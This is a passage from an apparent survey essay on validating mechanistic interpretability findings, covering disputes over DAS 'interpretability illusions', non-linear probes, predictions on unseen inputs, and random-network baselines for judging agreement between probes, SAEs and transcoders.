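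Patching the direction that DAS found in the MLP's activations removed 46.7% of the preference, but patching all of the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened it (−8%). At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation space have no effect on its output. When the researchers dropped the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, and still removed 127.5% after they dropped the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads.

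In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it is faulty. They apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, which has the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test even though the network obviously uses it.

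That result depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues describe a patch along the remaining direction, which means rescaling the vector to length 1, and this makes the output 5 again. (This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who say that rescaling would make the problem worse.) However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so it cannot distinguish the two directions. The tiny network's output depends on only one direction, and every vector that passes through the test ends up pointing along it. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

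Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider a partial shift meaningful because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three shifts of this size together would change it. A second experiment, about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and could have learned only to produce that one answer.

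Some of the dispute is over what counts as part of the network's computation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the hidden units gives the misleading direction the role of the third unit. In a transformer, the same kind of rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. The two groups' measurements agree well. Both found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases, and both found almost no effect by this measure in the MLP.

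*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation. It also proves that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Standard DAS training keeps rewarding larger effects, but when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

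By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had an inflated effect, since patching the whole activation there removed 123.6% of the preference. But the comparison would not reveal the misleading direction in the tiny network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Ordinary probes and SAE latents are not trained to have a large effect on the output, so a successful patch along one of them is less likely to be a product of training, unless researchers chose the latent for its effect.

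### Non-linear probes and clustering

A non-linear probe can expose a mistake that all three linear methods make. If a classifier with a hidden layer detects a concept in new texts and a linear probe cannot, the information is in the activations but not along a direction. However, the classifier may be computing the concept itself. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ and x₂, which show whether each of two words is present (1) or absent (0). No linear probe can detect that exactly one word is present, but two hidden units can:

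ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A nonlinear probe can learn to compute the XOR of two words' presence, which is 1 when exactly one of the words is present and 0 otherwise. The probe's success shows only that the activation contains information about whether each word is present. The network itself may never combine that information in this way. The same flexibility allowed Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer to learn random labels.

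Clustering, which groups nearby activations without labels, also does not rely on directions. If a concept corresponds to intermediate values, with other texts having higher or lower ones, clustering might find three groups and isolate the middle one, which no single latent or linear probe could do. But the groups depend on how researchers measure distance, and clustering would cut a continuous curve into pieces, much as an SAE does.

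Researchers can also intervene non-linearly by training an invertible neural network to translate an activation into new coordinates, replacing some of these with values from another run, and translating the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, translations reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task with Mary and John in language models with random weights. They also worked for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm unless something limits what the translation can compute.

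This makes recent progress on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables. The models may store those variables non-linearly, or the methods may be computing part of the variables themselves. Applying the same methods to copies of the models with random weights would help separate these explanations. The complexity of the translation may also be more informative than its score, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed.

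### Predictions about new inputs

Sometimes two interpretations fit all the existing evidence and make different predictions only for inputs that nobody has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might use gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy for it. Both interpretations can be reproducible. To decide between them, researchers could write down what each one predicts for sentences in which the profession suggests one gender and the text states another, then compare the predictions with the model's translations. This test would not rely on linearity, sparsity or the original labels.

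Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested predictions of this kind on 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition. All the models learned to classify strings like these almost perfectly, but they differed in how they classified strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

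In some models, attention heads picked out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern using only strings like those in training, and models that had it usually applied the nesting rule to strings unlike those in training. Yet ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, even though the pattern was a good sign that a model had learned it. A correct prediction can therefore support an interpretation of what a network does without confirming that a particular latent does it.

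Predictions also need a baseline, because a correct prediction adds little support for the latent behind it if examples of the model's decisions alone allow equally good predictions. *Pando* (2026) measures how accurately agents with different interpretability tools predict a model's decisions in new cases. Over three scenarios, agents that saw only examples averaged 74.9%, the same as agents with an SAE tool. Agents with a circuit-tracing tool averaged 73.3%, and those with the best gradient-based tool reached 79.7%.

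### Agreement on a random network

The dead salmon in the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper recommends running the same interpretability method on random copies of a network and calculating

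p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applies the test to linear probes on BERT, using 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

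The same approach could test agreement between methods. Researchers would fix a list of concepts and the criteria for a match, then train a probe, an SAE and a transcoder on both the trained network and a random copy. They would count how often the methods agree in each network. Nobody appears to have published such a test, as existing studies compare probes or SAEs with random baselines one method at a time.

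Suppose the methods agree on 60% of concepts in the trained network and 45% in the random one. If the random network represents the case where a feature is not real, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.45 = 1.33 and would raise the probability that a feature is real from 0.50 to only 0.57. If the methods agreed on 5% of concepts in the random network, the ratio would be 12 and the probability would rise to 0.92.

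A low p-value would not make the agreement stronger evidence. If the trained network's 60% were higher than the figure for every one of 100 random copies, and those copies averaged 45%, p would be about 0.01, but the likelihood ratio would be 1.33. With only 100 concepts and one random copy, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.0 to 1.7 if the concepts were independent.

The calculation also assumes that every concept on the list is real in the trained network. If only half are real, and the methods agree on 45% of the rest, they must agree on 75% of the real ones to reach 60% overall. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75/0.45 = 1.67, and agreement raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.63.

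A bigger problem is that some agreements in the random network may be correct, as with the punctuation latents mentioned earlier. Suppose the random network really carries 40 of 100 concepts and the methods agree on all 40. The remaining 5 agreements are false alarms among 60 absent concepts, a rate of 8% instead of 45%. The 40 should count as false alarms if the claim is that training produced the feature, but not if the claim is that the activations contain the information.

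A random network can also make agreement look too reliable. A trained network may have learned a feature that nearly coincides with the labelled concept, like the imagined "schmarmful intent", and the methods may all detect that feature instead of the concept. This error can't occur in a random network because it has no learned features.

Randomising every weight in a copy of the network tests whether agreement between the methods depends on anything the network learned, while keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether it depends on what those layers learned. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the token vectors alone predicted the locations of places with an R² of about 0.45, which fell only to about 0.38 after the vectors passed through random layers. Keeping the token vectors in the random copy therefore avoids crediting the later layers with information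 the vectors already contained.
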